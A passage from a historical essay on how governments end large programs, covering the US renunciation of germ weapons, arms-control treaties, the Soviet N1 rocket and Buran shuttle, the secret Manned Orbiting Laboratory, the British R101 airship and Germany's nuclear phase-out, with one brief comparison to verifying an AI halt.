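The United States gave up its biological weapons without receiving anything in exchange. Nixon renounced them on November 25, 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. He added toxins in February 1970, and the Army had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

This fits the skeptics' claim well, although the weapons had not failed. Secret field trials had shown they could kill on a huge scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that such weapons were not worth having, because those countries might otherwise adopt them as a cheap answer to American nuclear arms. The government was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. Because it had a large nuclear arsenal, it could give up germ weapons without losing much military strength.

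The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its program. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, and the secret program grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the program to British intelligence, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

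The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Countries could count missile launchers by satellite, but a plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccine. Proposals for an international halt to AI have to solve a similar problem. The Soviet program's backers could continue it as long as they kept it hidden. Ken Alibek, once a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that his colleagues had not believed the Americans had ended their own program.

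### Paying for a program in order to trade it away

Officials who want to protect a program during negotiations often call it a bargaining chip. If Congress cancels the weapon, they argue, the other country gets what it wants without giving anything up. The Nixon administration made this argument for Safeguard in 1970, and the Senate again declined to cut off funding. Supporters of the argument most often cite the INF Treaty, because the Soviets agreed to destroy the SS-20s only after NATO had deployed comparable missiles.

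Woolf doubts that the history shows this. People who make the argument tend to start with a successful treaty and look back for the spending that preceded it. Nobody can know how the 1972 negotiations would have gone without Safeguard. Soviet leaders knew how close the Senate votes had been, and they may have wanted limits because missile defense was expensive for them too. When the American missiles reached Europe in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks. They returned in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power.

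Another problem with the argument is that a bargaining chip gains institutional backers like any other program. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, urged the Pentagon to continue with a long-range cruise missile partly so that he could trade it away. The services came to value the missile, and Kissinger later complained that they would not give it up. A treaty banned the ground-launched version in 1987, but by then 14 years had passed and hundreds of the missiles had been built.

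The MX, a large American missile with multiple warheads, had a similar history. In 1983 the Reagan administration defended it as a bargaining chip that could win cuts in the heaviest Soviet missiles. Woolf finds no evidence that the administration planned to cancel it, and the 1991 strategic arms treaty did not restrict it. The United States agreed to eliminate the MX only in 1993, in a second treaty, START II, when the Pentagon had largely lost interest in the missile. That treaty never took effect, and the United States retired the missile on its own by 2005.

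A government using a weapon as a bargaining chip must also convince the other country that it will build the weapon. At the same time, it has to persuade legislators who dislike the weapon that it will trade it away, even though both audiences can read the same speeches.

### How long a treaty lasts

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but a president can leave one with much less support. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required by the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002 without a vote in Congress. Thirty-two House members sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case.

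According to Maurer, officials in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff insisted in 1972 that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either country withdraw to protect its "supreme interests". They also made sure that research and some testing could continue. They saw the treaty as a way to hold the Soviets back until Congress was ready to pay for a better system. The wait lasted 30 years, and the defenses that followed did not use nuclear interceptors, as Safeguard had.

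Russia responded to the withdrawal by abandoning START II, which would have eliminated its heaviest missiles. A president who revives a banned program therefore risks reviving the other side's programs too, a risk that doesn't arise when Congress restores funding for a particle accelerator.

The INF Treaty ended on August 2, 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of accusing Russia of violating it with a new cruise missile. Sixteen days later, the Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. The test could happen so soon because the Pentagon used a version of its sea-launched missile, which the treaty did not cover. By 2024, the US Army had sent a launcher for ground-launched missiles of this kind to the Philippines, and Russia had fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine.

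The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about three decades, while Carter's cancellation of the B-1 lasted four years. Nobody has revived Safeguard, the Pershing II or the SS-20, but governments returned to missile defenses and intermediate-range missiles when they wanted them again. The 1963 test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention remain in force. A country can leave either on three months' notice, so Orion and the American germ weapons program probably remain cancelled mainly because no president has wanted to revive them.

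## Cancellation without a free parliament or press: the Soviet N1 and Buran

Soviet officers had no independent legislature to turn to when Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the SS-23 missile over their objections. But the Soviet Union's N1 moon rocket and its space shuttle, Buran, suggest that stopping a program is not easy even in a state without open opposition. A few officials ended the N1 in 1974 against the wishes of many of the people building it, but this was almost five years after the United States had won the race to the Moon. Buran flew once, in 1988, and then ran out of money as the Soviet state fell apart.

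### How Soviet programs won approval

Major Soviet space programs began with a secret decree from the Central Committee of the Communist Party and the Council of Ministers, which industry leaders often drafted. *A secret uncovered* (Siddiqi, 2004) describes the decree of August 3, 1964, which ordered a Moon landing by 1967 or 1968. The party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to it in person on July 17. Seven people then signed the formal request: four industrial managers, a scientist and two chief designers.

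A chief designer ran each design bureau, which did much the same job as an American prime contractor. Sergei Korolev's bureau had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and was in charge of the N1. Ministries controlled the factories, and the government's Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the work.

Officials were supposed to choose the best of several competing designs, but Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, found that the commission often approved more than one for the same job. Its leaders knew missiles but not spaceflight, and they were afraid of offending a designer's patrons. Designers exaggerated what their systems could do and warned that the Americans were ahead, just as American contractors warned about the Soviets.

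A Soviet designer could lose a program when his political patron lost power. The 1964 decree gave the Moon landing to Korolev and a simpler flight around the Moon to Vladimir Chelomey, whose bureau employed Khrushchev's son. Khrushchev was removed that October. A year later, Korolev had taken over the flight around the Moon, and work on Chelomey's spacecraft had stopped. Lewis found a similar danger for American agencies, which were more likely to end under a president from a different party.

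### The quarrel over the N1's engines

Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, wanted the N1 to use propellants that stay liquid at ordinary temperatures. The military liked them because a missile could stand fueled and ready to launch. Korolev preferred liquid oxygen and kerosene, which could lift more and were not toxic.

In July 1962 a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, unanimously sided with Korolev. Glushko refused to build oxygen engines for the N1, and Khrushchev could not reconcile the two men. Korolev gave the work to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft-engine designer whose bureau had never flown a rocket engine. According to Siddiqi, Glushko kept trying to undermine the project.

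The N1 also lacked a strong military sponsor. Korolev had told the leadership that it could launch "space battle stations", but the idea did not come from the armed forces, and senior officers saw little need for such a powerful rocket. No Soviet service defended the N1 the way the Marines defended the V-22.

### Four failures and a lost race

The N1 was 105 meters tall and had 30 engines in its first stage. It was supposed to send two cosmonauts to the Moon, one of whom would land. All four test launches failed, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The N1 Moon rocket*:

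| Date | Failure |
|---|---|
| February 21, 1969 | 69 seconds after liftoff |
| July 3, 1969 | At liftoff |
| June 27, 1971 | 50 seconds after liftoff |
| November 23, 1972 | About 107 seconds after liftoff |

Apollo 11 landed on the Moon 17 days after the second failure. The Kremlin had approved the N1 for Moon missions to get there first, so the rocket had now lost its main purpose. Its designers proposed a lunar base as its new purpose and planned to use two rockets for each expedition so that three cosmonauts could land.

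The N1's launch failures helped trigger its cancellation, but the last failure came about 18 months earlier. The delay may be partly because nobody wanted the blame. *Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011) explains that formally stopping the work meant giving a reason, adding up the losses and perhaps punishing someone. Boris Chertok was a deputy to Korolev and then to Vasily Mishin, who took over the bureau when Korolev died in 1966.

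### The decision of May 1974

In early May 1974, Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary for the defense industry, called eight officials to a private meeting about the N1. He did not invite Mishin, Kuznetsov or any of the rocket's other designers. Keldysh said he had no serious scientific program that would justify such a large rocket. The two ministers whose factories built the N1 and its engines also supported ending it, although they would have to find other work for tens of thousands of people.

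On May 21 the government replaced Mishin with Glushko and merged their two bureaus into a new organization, NPO Energia. RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket* reports that Glushko ordered development of the N1 to stop on June 5. On June 24 he asked Boris Dorofeyev, the N1's chief designer, to write an order ending the project. Dorofeyev refused, so Glushko wrote it himself. The Military-Industrial Commission had not approved the decision, and the council of chief designers had not met.

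A fifth N1 was nearly ready, and its engineers hoped to launch it by the end of the year. They had many allies. The factory in Kuibyshev had started making parts for several more rockets, and Nikolai Pilyugin, who designed the control system, complained that his factory was full of N1 orders. But the engineers and their allies could appeal only to the leadership that had made the decision. Officers at the launch site held an all-night party meeting and wrote to the next party congress, asking to test three rockets that were already prepared. Chertok says their letter never reached the delegates. Another contractor wrote to the Central Committee, and an acquaintance there phoned to ask him to come and take the letter back.

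The government did not formally end the program until February 1976, 21 months after Ustinov's meeting. Chertok says the government wrote off 6 billion rubles, while RussianSpaceWeb estimates the spending at about 4 billion. The Soviet press did not report the project until August 1989, when the newspaper *Izvestia* put the cost at 4.5 billion.

Secrecy spared the Soviet leaders from explaining the failure to the public. In 1974 the American newscaster Walter Cronkite said that the Russians had never been in the race to the Moon. But secrecy also kept newspapers and legislators from asking why work continued after Apollo 11. Congress ended the Super Collider 16 months after the House first voted against it. The Soviet leaders needed far fewer people's consent to stop the N1, but they took much longer to face the decision.

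Glushko reportedly ordered the remaining hardware destroyed. By 1976 workers had dismantled two complete rockets, a full-scale prototype and parts for as many as seven more. Some pieces became storage sheds, gazebos and playground equipment at the launch site. Many of the engines survived, and an American company later used some in its Antares rocket.

### Where the memoirs disagree

Chertok believed that the N1 was close to success. The fifth rocket had improved engines, and Kuznetsov's bureau had carried out 220 test firings with 76 engines of the new type. But Chertok had spent years on the N1, which may have biased him toward thinking it worth finishing. RussianSpaceWeb is more skeptical and points out that an Antares rocket exploded in 2014 even though it used far fewer of the old engines. That explosion is weak evidence because the engines were about 40 years old.

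The number of engines was a problem in any case. If each one had a 99% chance of working, all 30 would work on only about 74% of flights (0.99³⁰). The N1 could shut down a faulty engine and keep flying, but an explosion could destroy the engines around it.

Accounts of Ustinov's meeting come largely from Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the industry's main research institute. He recalled that everyone supported cancellation, though he also said he had argued for a fifth launch. According to Chertok, Mozzhorin was the only one who objected, and Sergei Afanasyev, the minister for the rocket industry, phoned him the next morning to say he had been right. If this is true, at least one of the officials who voted to end the N1 had private doubts. But Mozzhorin told the story many years later, and it makes him look brave and farsighted.

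Glushko told Chertok that he had not sought Mishin's job and was obeying the Politburo, the party's top leadership. This sounds self-serving, since he had opposed the N1 for more than a decade. The timing partly supports him, because Ustinov held the meeting before Glushko had any authority over the rocket. Colleagues also assumed that he would not have dared to issue the order without Ustinov's approval.

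### Did a rival take the place of an opposition?

In the United States, outside experts and members of Congress publicly attacked Clinch River and the Super Collider. Glushko partly filled this role inside the Soviet system. He understood rocket engines as well as anyone, did not depend on the N1 for his living, and could offer an alternative. Without a critic like him, Ustinov might have had trouble finding anyone to run the bureau after the cancellation.

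But Glushko could not end the N1 alone. He had lost the argument in 1962, and the project continued for 12 more years until Ustinov turned against it. An opposition in a legislature can win votes from the government's side, but Glushko needed the support of a few leaders, and for most of that time he did not have enough of it.

A rival also has little reason to save money. At a meeting on August 13, 1974, Glushko asked Ustinov for 12 billion rubles, at least twice what the N1 had cost, for a new family of rockets, a lunar base and flights to Mars. Vladimir Barmin, who designed launch sites, said the real cost would be double Glushko's figure. He crossed the new rockets off the blackboard and proposed an improved N1 instead. Ivan Serbin, a senior party official, said the country did not have 12 billion rubles to spend.

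Most of Chertok's account of the meeting describes an argument over what to build next. Ustinov promised to try to give the designers everything they needed, then reminded them that the money came at the expense of "the people's needs". American programs can also lose to rival systems, but legislators with no stake in either system can vote to spend the money elsewhere or not spend it at all.

On February 17, 1976, the leadership ordered a reusable space shuttle, Buran, and a giant rocket to carry it, later named Energia. Glushko had wanted a lunar base and a new family of rockets, but the base and most of the rockets were never built. By defeating the N1, he had gained control of its engineers and factories, but the leadership still decided what those engineers and factories would build.

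### The Soviet answer to the Space Shuttle

The 1976 decree listed countering the "likely adversary" in space as Buran's first purpose. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* (2020) explains that Soviet analysts did not believe NASA's claim that the American Space Shuttle would make launches cheaper. They were right about the cost but wrongly concluded that the shuttle must have a hidden military purpose. The decree specified a vehicle that could take 30 tons into orbit and bring 20 tons back, close to what the American shuttle was designed to carry.

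On March 24, 1976, five weeks after the decree to build Buran, Keldysh signed a study claiming that the American shuttle could dive into the atmosphere over Moscow, drop a nuclear bomb and climb away again. Yet several veterans later said that this study had persuaded the leadership to build Buran. Chertok quotes himself describing the same threat to colleagues in 1974, but The Space Review reports that the researchers began work only in early 1975. He probably added the story to the speech from memory, which is a reason to be cautious about the other long speeches in his book.

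An official quoted in the Moscow Times' *Factory Junks Buran Shuttles* said that the Buran program involved several thousand factories across the Soviet Union. Energia's engines caused trouble for years, and in June 1982 one exploded and destroyed its test stand. Glushko insisted on a separate stand where engineers could test the whole rocket on the ground, and Ustinov, by then defense minister, helped him get it despite the cost.

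Energia first flew in May 1987. On November 15, 1988, it launched Buran without a crew. The shuttle circled the Earth twice and landed automatically in a strong crosswind, but neither Buran nor Energia flew again.

### How Buran ended

By then Buran had lost much of its protection. Ustinov had died in 1984, and Glushko died in January 1989, less than two months after the flight. The Soviet economy had been stagnant for years, and Chladek's *A Brief History of Soviet Space Shuttle Buran, Part Two* attributes the end of the flights mainly to a lack of money. Improving relations with the United States had also weakened the military case for copying its shuttle.

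Censorship was also breaking down. JPRS's *USSR* (1991), a collection of translated articles, includes one that called for cuts to the space program and another that described the Mir space station as a technical and economic failure. Because critics could now attack space spending in print, Buran's last years are a poor test of how a closed state ends a program.

The Soviet Union, which had ordered Buran, dissolved in December 1991. Russia set up its own space agency in 1992 but made no provision for Buran, according to Popular Science's *Why the Soviet space shuttle was left to rot*, which adds that nobody ever formally cancelled the program. But the Moscow Times says the Russian government cancelled it in 1993 for lack of funds, and *Buran grounded* (1993) says President Boris Yeltsin made the decision on June 30 of that year. By then Buran had not flown for more than four years.

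Despite a lack of money, Russia kept the Mir space station in orbit and planned another, Mir-2. In February 1993 a Russian newspaper called Mir-2 the "key project" of the new space program, according to JPRS's *Central Eurasia* (1993). Russia had to choose which projects to save, and the stations could use older rockets that were still in production.

Soviet leaders cancelled the N1 while they still had money to spend. They moved its engineers and factories to other projects, which must have made the loss easier to accept. Buran's workers had no comparable program to move to. One factory that had worked on the shuttles turned to making buses, diapers, disposable syringes and passenger planes.

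The Soviet collapse also made Buran harder to revive. After cancelling the N1, the Soviet Union still had the organization to build another giant rocket, and did so within 13 years. But after the collapse, Buran's suppliers were scattered among several countries, and the factory official quoted by The Moscow Times saw no way to restart the program. In 2002 a hangar roof fell in and destroyed the only Buran that had flown. Engines derived from Energia's survived, and some later powered American rockets.

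## Cancellation in secret: the Manned Orbiting Laboratory

Secrecy probably prolonged the N1 program, as critics of secret programs would expect. If voters and most legislators can't see what a program costs or how badly it is going, few people can demand an end to it. But secrecy might also make a program easier to cancel, because its supporters can't explain in public what it is for, and legislators may not know that it employs their constituents.

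The Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL), a small US Air Force space station, is a good test of both claims because it was partly secret. President Lyndon Johnson announced it on August 25, 1965, and the government cancelled it on June 10, 1969, before any crew had flown.

The fullest account is *History of the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) Program* (Berger, 1970), which an Air Force historian wrote part-time for the program office. It stayed classified until Outzen published it in *The DORIAN Files Revealed* (2015), with bracketed substitutes for words that were still secret. Berger puts the total cost at $1.54 billion, although the items he lists add up to about $1.47 billion. He plainly regretted the cancellation but quotes the program's opponents at length.

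### A space station with a cover story

Johnson told the public that MOL would show what people could do in space and how that could help national defense, but its main purpose was to photograph Soviet and Chinese weapons. Two astronauts would spend 30 days in orbit, look for interesting targets through a telescope and aim a very large camera, code-named DORIAN. The Space Review's *Exquisitely unnecessary* reports that the camera could have shown objects as small as four inches across. The Air Force ran the space station, and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency in charge of spy satellites, was responsible for the camera.

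Newspapers could therefore follow MOL's budget and delays without knowing what the money was for. The expected cost rose from $1.5 billion to $3 billion, and the first crewed flight slipped from December 1969 to mid-1972. Until early 1969, engineers were also developing a version that could fly without astronauts. Papers released by the National Reconnaissance Office show that the government never announced this version, so outsiders could not ask why MOL needed a crew if the camera could work without one.

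### Cameras that needed no crew

The NRO already had an uncrewed satellite, GAMBIT-3, that took detailed pictures and dropped the film back to Earth in capsules. By March 1968 it could show objects 13 to 15 inches across, and its designers expected to get below a foot. That month, officials described its results to George Mahon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, and two colleagues. Mahon thought the pictures looked so good that "we ought to be able to slip the MOL." The few legislators who knew MOL's real purpose also knew about GAMBIT-3, its competitor.

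Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, doubted that sharper pictures were worth the price. The agency concluded in May 1968 that such pictures would be useful but would not significantly change any important estimate of Soviet or Chinese forces. Ivan Selin, a Pentagon analyst, pointed out that the strength of Soviet air defenses depended largely on electronics, which photographs would not reveal.

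MOL's supporters replied that finer detail would let analysts learn two or three years sooner how well a new Soviet weapon performed, which could affect American decisions worth billions of dollars. They also expected the pictures to help verify an arms treaty. The argument was hard to settle because analysts had little experience with such sharp pictures of Soviet territory. As late as September 1969, an NRO officer noted that nobody had compiled a single list of targets that required pictures this sharp.

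The budget office estimated that each MOL mission would cost about $150 million, compared with $23 million for GAMBIT-3.

### Vietnam and a new administration

The Vietnam War was using up the money MOL needed. In 1968 Congress required Johnson to cut $6 billion from the next year's spending in exchange for a tax increase, and half of that had to come from the Pentagon. MOL received $515 million of the $600 million its managers had wanted. Each such cut delayed the first flight and raised the total cost, which made the program harder to defend the following year.

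Richard Nixon took office in January 1969. The new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had supported MOL in Congress, and in March Laird's deputy, David Packard, approved a plan for four crewed flights. But Robert Mayo, Nixon's budget director, wanted to end the program.

By then MOL had public critics too. Robert Benson, a former Pentagon official, ranked it "dead last on any rational scale of national priorities" in *The Washington Monthly* and called it a copy of NASA's work. The criticism was reasonable given the cover story, and the Air Force could not answer it without revealing the camera. Representative Durward Hall, who had received a secret briefing, urged General James Stewart, MOL's vice director, to release more information so that colleagues would not judge the program without knowing its purpose.

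But people who learned the truth about MOL did not always support it. John Blandford, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, said the country "could buy the Kremlin" for $3 billion and that he could not support MOL if it was only for reconnaissance. Stewart did better with Senate aides by showing them a picture of a Soviet submarine with its missiles exposed. However, the picture's resolution was 12 inches, close to what GAMBIT-3 could already do.

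### HEXAGON, cancelled and restored

The government was also developing HEXAGON, an uncrewed satellite that would photograph huge areas in less detail than MOL. HEXAGON was entirely secret, and the CIA managed its camera. On April 9, 1969, Mayo and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended ending both programs. Nixon tentatively agreed to cancel HEXAGON and to cut MOL's budget for the next year from $525 million to $360 million, according to a memorandum that Berg forwarded in *HEXAGON Budget Issue* (1969).

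According to Day's *The hour of the wolf*, Helms persuaded Nixon to delay HEXAGON's cancellation for two weeks. The United States was preparing for talks with the Soviet Union on limiting nuclear weapons. To check an agreement, it would have to search all Soviet territory for forbidden missiles and bombers. HEXAGON could do that, but MOL's camera photographed such small areas that it could miss a missile base a few kilometers away.

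On April 21 Mayo suggested that Nixon cancel MOL instead of HEXAGON, which would save about as much money. He added that HEXAGON might reassure members of Congress who worried about policing a treaty.

MOL had far more visible backing than HEXAGON. About 65,000 people worked on MOL, including those at suppliers, and Congress had debated it in public, while the government did not acknowledge HEXAGON until 2011. But Helms, who could appeal directly to the president, supported HEXAGON, and it did a job that no other satellite did as well. Its cost also grew to more than twice the first estimate, but because it was secret, it avoided a critical article like Benson's on MOL.

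### Nixon's decision

Laird, Stewart and Air Force Secretary Robert Seamans made the case for MOL to Nixon on Saturday, May 17. Kissinger, Mayo and Mayo's aide James Schlesinger were the only others present, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Meeting with the President re MOL* (1969). Seamans offered to find $350 million elsewhere in the Air Force budget to save the program. On the way out, he reminded Nixon that MOL's most expensive year would be fiscal 1971. Nixon replied that fiscal 1970 was the immediate concern.

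Nixon also had advice from a panel led by Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera. It favored dropping the astronauts, keeping the laboratory's camera for an uncrewed satellite, and giving the highest priority to a satellite that could transmit pictures immediately. Film capsules could arrive too late. According to The Space Review's *Intersections in real time*, one came down in August 1968 with clear evidence that Soviet forces were about to invade Czechoslovakia, but the invasion had already happened.

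Day believes that Nixon cancelled MOL to pay for the new satellite. The record of the May meeting shows that Nixon knew about the idea. But the U.S. Air Force's *MOL Decision* (1969), a set of papers dated June 6, argues from the need to cut spending and does not mention it. The government did not approve the satellite, later named KENNEN, until 1971. The budget was probably the main reason for the cancellation, and the satellite a secondary one.

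The June papers compared three options:

| Option | Cost in fiscal 1970 | Remaining development cost | Cost of each launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with astronauts | $525 million | $1.295 billion | $130–140 million |
| Put the camera on an uncrewed satellite | $250 million | $845 million to $1.045 billion | About $70 million |
| End everything | $97 million | $97 million | None |

Nixon had already chosen the second. Berger could not establish exactly when, but the Pentagon's research chief, John Foster, phoned Stewart with the news on June 5.

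### Who learned what

Stewart told General Joseph Bleymaier, who managed the project in California, to keep the decision from the staff until the end of work on Monday, June 9. That day, Stewart (1969) sent Bleymaier further orders, with instructions to destroy all but one copy of the message. The contractors were to learn of the cancellation on Tuesday at or just before 10:30 a.m., when Packard was due to announce it to the press.

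Four committee chairmen received a fuller explanation. In a classified letter to Mahon, the Department of Defense (1969) said that work on the camera would continue secretly, although the public announcement would indicate that the whole program had ended. The department expected to save about $275 million in the first year. An earlier draft had asked the chairmen not to probe "too deeply", but Packard's final letters omitted this request.

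The notice that the Department of Defense (1969) prepared for other members of Congress did not mention reconnaissance. The accompanying list of MOL's main contractors in 16 states omitted Eastman Kodak, which was building the camera and had 1,684 people on the project. A representative from Kodak's home city of Rochester, New York, could not have learned from the notice that there were jobs there to defend.

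The Space Review's *All alone in the night* says an official was praising MOL to a congressional committee when someone passed him a note about the cancellation, and people in the room protested loudly. The article gives no source for the story. Berger found that few members of Congress other than Senator Howard Cannon of Nevada expressed regret.

### After the announcement

The program's main contractors cut their MOL workforce from 12,966 to 897 by the end of September. Susan Kasparian, a California high school student whose father had lost his job, wrote to Laird that "the past four years have been a waste" for everyone on the program. The contractors first claimed $137 million in closing costs. The Air Force rejected their demand for full fees and had reduced the bill to $128 million by December.

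The Air Force had selected 17 astronauts for MOL, according to Space.com's *Declassified*. Eight moved to NASA, seven of them as astronauts, and all seven later flew on the Space Shuttle. NASA also took over a $30 million simulator, and Air Force laboratories and a university received other equipment.

Some people in the program thought MOL would have survived if the Air Force had flown a crew early, without waiting for the camera. As early as 1964, General William Momyer had warned against making reconnaissance the only reason for putting Air Force crews in space. The Air Force never found another mission that the Pentagon would pay for, so it had little other justification for MOL once uncrewed satellites could take good enough pictures.

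Secrecy made MOL harder to defend in public, but its supporters held senior posts, briefed important legislators and argued their case to the president in person. They lost mainly to people who knew about the camera and the alternatives, so secrecy doesn't seem to have decided the outcome. It also protected MOL, because the public could not see that uncrewed satellites were already doing much of its job.

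### Two other secret cancellations

The camera did not last much longer. In April 1971 the NRO's director, John McLucas, wrote that, to afford KENNEN, the agency had ended all work toward a satellite with such high resolution. The government had announced the end of MOL in 1969, but it did not announce the end of the remaining camera work.

An earlier case was Samos, a group of Air Force satellites. Two of its cameras, the E-1 and E-2, developed film in orbit and transmitted the pictures by radio. Air Force generals wanted a system under their own control, but these cameras could send very few pictures. The officer in charge, Colonel William King, concluded in 1961 that satellites returning film in capsules were much better, and the Air Force soon cancelled both cameras.

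In all three cases, cleared officials compared a program with another secret system and chose the other system. MOL was unusual because it also had a public budget, public critics and thousands of workers who knew they were part of it.

### Who sees secret budgets now

In MOL's day, a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees oversaw spy satellites. The Senate created an intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. About 40 of the 535 members of Congress now sit on the two committees. The government publishes the total intelligence budget, which was about $106 billion in fiscal 2024, but the figures for individual programs are in classified annexes. Members outside the committees can ask to read the annexes in a secure room but may not discuss them in public.

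The Pentagon has stricter rules for its most sensitive projects, called special access programs, which once included the Navy's A-12 aircraft. Federal law requires the defense secretary to report on them each year to the armed services committees and the defense appropriators, and to notify these committees 30 days before starting a new one. The secretary can withhold some details from the reports and give them only to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

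When few legislators know about a program, each has more influence over it. Day reports in *Intersections in real time* that officials hesitated to request money for KENNEN in 1971 partly because they expected trouble from one senator, Allen Ellender, who chaired the Appropriations Committee.

But a legislator who fails to persuade colleagues in a closed session cannot appeal to anyone outside it. In December 2004 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, complained on the Senate floor about an expensive program that the committee had tried for two years to end. He could not name it or say what was wrong with it. Journalists identified it as a stealth satellite and reported in 2007 that the director of national intelligence had cancelled it, but the government has never confirmed this.

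Nobody outside the government can calculate how often secret programs end. The known cases are those that officials later declassified, and officials are much less likely to declassify a program that is still running. Some work also disappears from public view after a public cancellation, as some surveillance research did in 2003.

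## Accidents as triggers: airships, reactors and spacecraft

The Manned Orbiting Laboratory ended after a private argument over money, not an accident. When a program ends after a crash or a fire, people usually name the accident as the cause. Plans and budgets from before the accident can help show whether the program would have ended at about the same time anyway. If officials were preparing ten more years of work and dropped the plan within months of the accident, the accident was probably the trigger. If the money was already running out, the accident may have affected little more than the timing. By this test, the N1's launch failures look like a weak explanation for its cancellation, because Soviet leaders waited about 18 months after the last failure before they stopped the rocket.

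### Britain's two airships

In the 1920s an aeroplane could fly only 300 to 500 miles without landing, and travelling from Britain to India or Canada meant a long sea voyage. Rigid airships, which have a metal frame filled with bags of hydrogen, had already crossed the Atlantic. In October 1923 the air minister, Sir Samuel Hoare, announced that Britain would pay for six large airships, according to HistoryNet. A Labour government took office the next year and cut the number to two. A subsidiary of the engineering company Vickers would build R100, and the state's Royal Airship Works at Cardington would build R101.

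Hoare was back in office by 1926 and told the empire's prime ministers that having two ships was a form of insurance. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, gives the wording in a later debate, *Statement by the Prime Minister*: "a purely accidental failure of one ship should not terminate the whole programme."

Both ships first flew in late 1929. *The R.101 story* (Davison, 2015) describes them as late, over budget and badly short of lift. R101's designers expected a gross lift of 150 tons and a fixed weight of 90 tons, leaving 60 tons for everything the ship had to carry. The actual figures were 148 and 113, leaving 35. Fuel for the first leg of the journey to India, as far as Egypt, took 25 tons of that, so 10 tons remained for the crew, passengers, water, ballast and mail. According to UK Parliament's *H M Airship R101*, neither ship could carry the 100 passengers originally required.

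R100 flew to Montreal in the summer of 1930 in just under 79 hours and came back in 58. Winds over the St. Lawrence valley tore its fabric on the way out, and its cover was in poor condition by the time it got home (Airship Heritage Trust's *R.100* gives a detailed account). Meanwhile, workers at Cardington cut R101 in half to insert a new section with an extra gas bag.

The captain of the airship R101 wanted a 24-hour test flight of the lengthened ship, partly at high speed, followed by a full inspection. *Flight Testing the Titanic* (Gratton, 2014) reports that the flight lasted less than 17 hours and that there was no inspection. The air minister, Lord Thomson, had publicly promised that nobody would put pressure on the engineers. But he wanted the airship's flight to India to coincide with an Imperial Conference, and he expected to become viceroy of India.

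R101 left Cardington on the evening of October 4, 1930. Forecasters expected winds of 20 to 30 knots over northern France, but the ship met winds of about 50. Shortly after two in the morning it dived near Beauvais and hit the ground at about 14 miles an hour. Most or all of those aboard probably survived the impact, but the hydrogen caught fire and 48 of the 54 died, including Thomson and the director of civil aviation. At one point the line to see the coffins in Westminster Hall stretched two miles, according to the RAF Museum (2024).

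### The crash or the budget?

The government at first kept a reduced airship program. In May 1931 Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald gave Parliament three choices: continue building, scrap everything, or keep R100 as a flying laboratory with a small staff. A committee on public spending had recommended scrapping, which would have cost £20,000 a year. MacDonald chose the laboratory, at £120,000 to £140,000 a year. An inquiry had concluded that escaping gas brought R101 down, and MacDonald argued that airships were neither a failure nor a proven success. Hoare, now in opposition, agreed. The Spectator (1931) called the plan "a cautious scheme" and accepted it.

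The plan lasted four months. During that summer's financial crisis the Labour cabinet broke up over spending cuts, and MacDonald formed a coalition to make them. On September 11 he told Parliament that the government would have to give up R100 after all, which would save £110,000 a year (Hansard (1931)). A scrap dealer paid £527 for the frame of the airship, which had cost £363,000.

The following March a new member of Parliament, Wellwood Johnston, applied much the same test as the one above and concluded that neither the disaster nor the need to save money would have ended so much alone, according to Hansard's *Airship Development*. The dates mostly support this. Three weeks before the crash, officials hoped to start new airships in July 1931. They had dropped those plans by May, before the worst of the financial crisis, so the crash probably stopped new construction. The September cuts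 then ended what was left.

If R101 had reached India, the government would still have faced the crisis of 1931 with two ships that could not do the job and a request for money to build larger ones. It would probably have postponed the new ships and might have kept the old ones flying for a while. Long-range aeroplanes would have overtaken airships before long, and the German airship *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. The crash therefore probably brought the end of the British programme forward by a few years.

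But that assumes Thomson could not have protected the program had he survived. Davison thinks the scheme might never have started without Thomson, who was a close friend of MacDonald. Nearly all the government's leading airship experts also died in the crash. The two-ship policy protected the country against losing one airship, but not against losing the people responsible for both.

Cost does not fully explain why the government broke up R100. The air ministry estimated that preserving the frame would cost about £1,000 a year, apart from the shed and other overheads. The member of Parliament for Cardington's district, which had lost most of its airship jobs, suspected that officials wanted to remove a temptation for future governments.

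### Germany after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Three days later the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, suspended a law that had extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors. Eight of them never ran again, and in June the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022. A gas shortage after Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until April 15, 2023.

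Germany's nuclear phase-out closed an industry by law rather than cancelling a state program, because power companies owned the reactors. It was prompted by the accident at Fukushima in Japan, although Germany's reactor safety commission reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power.

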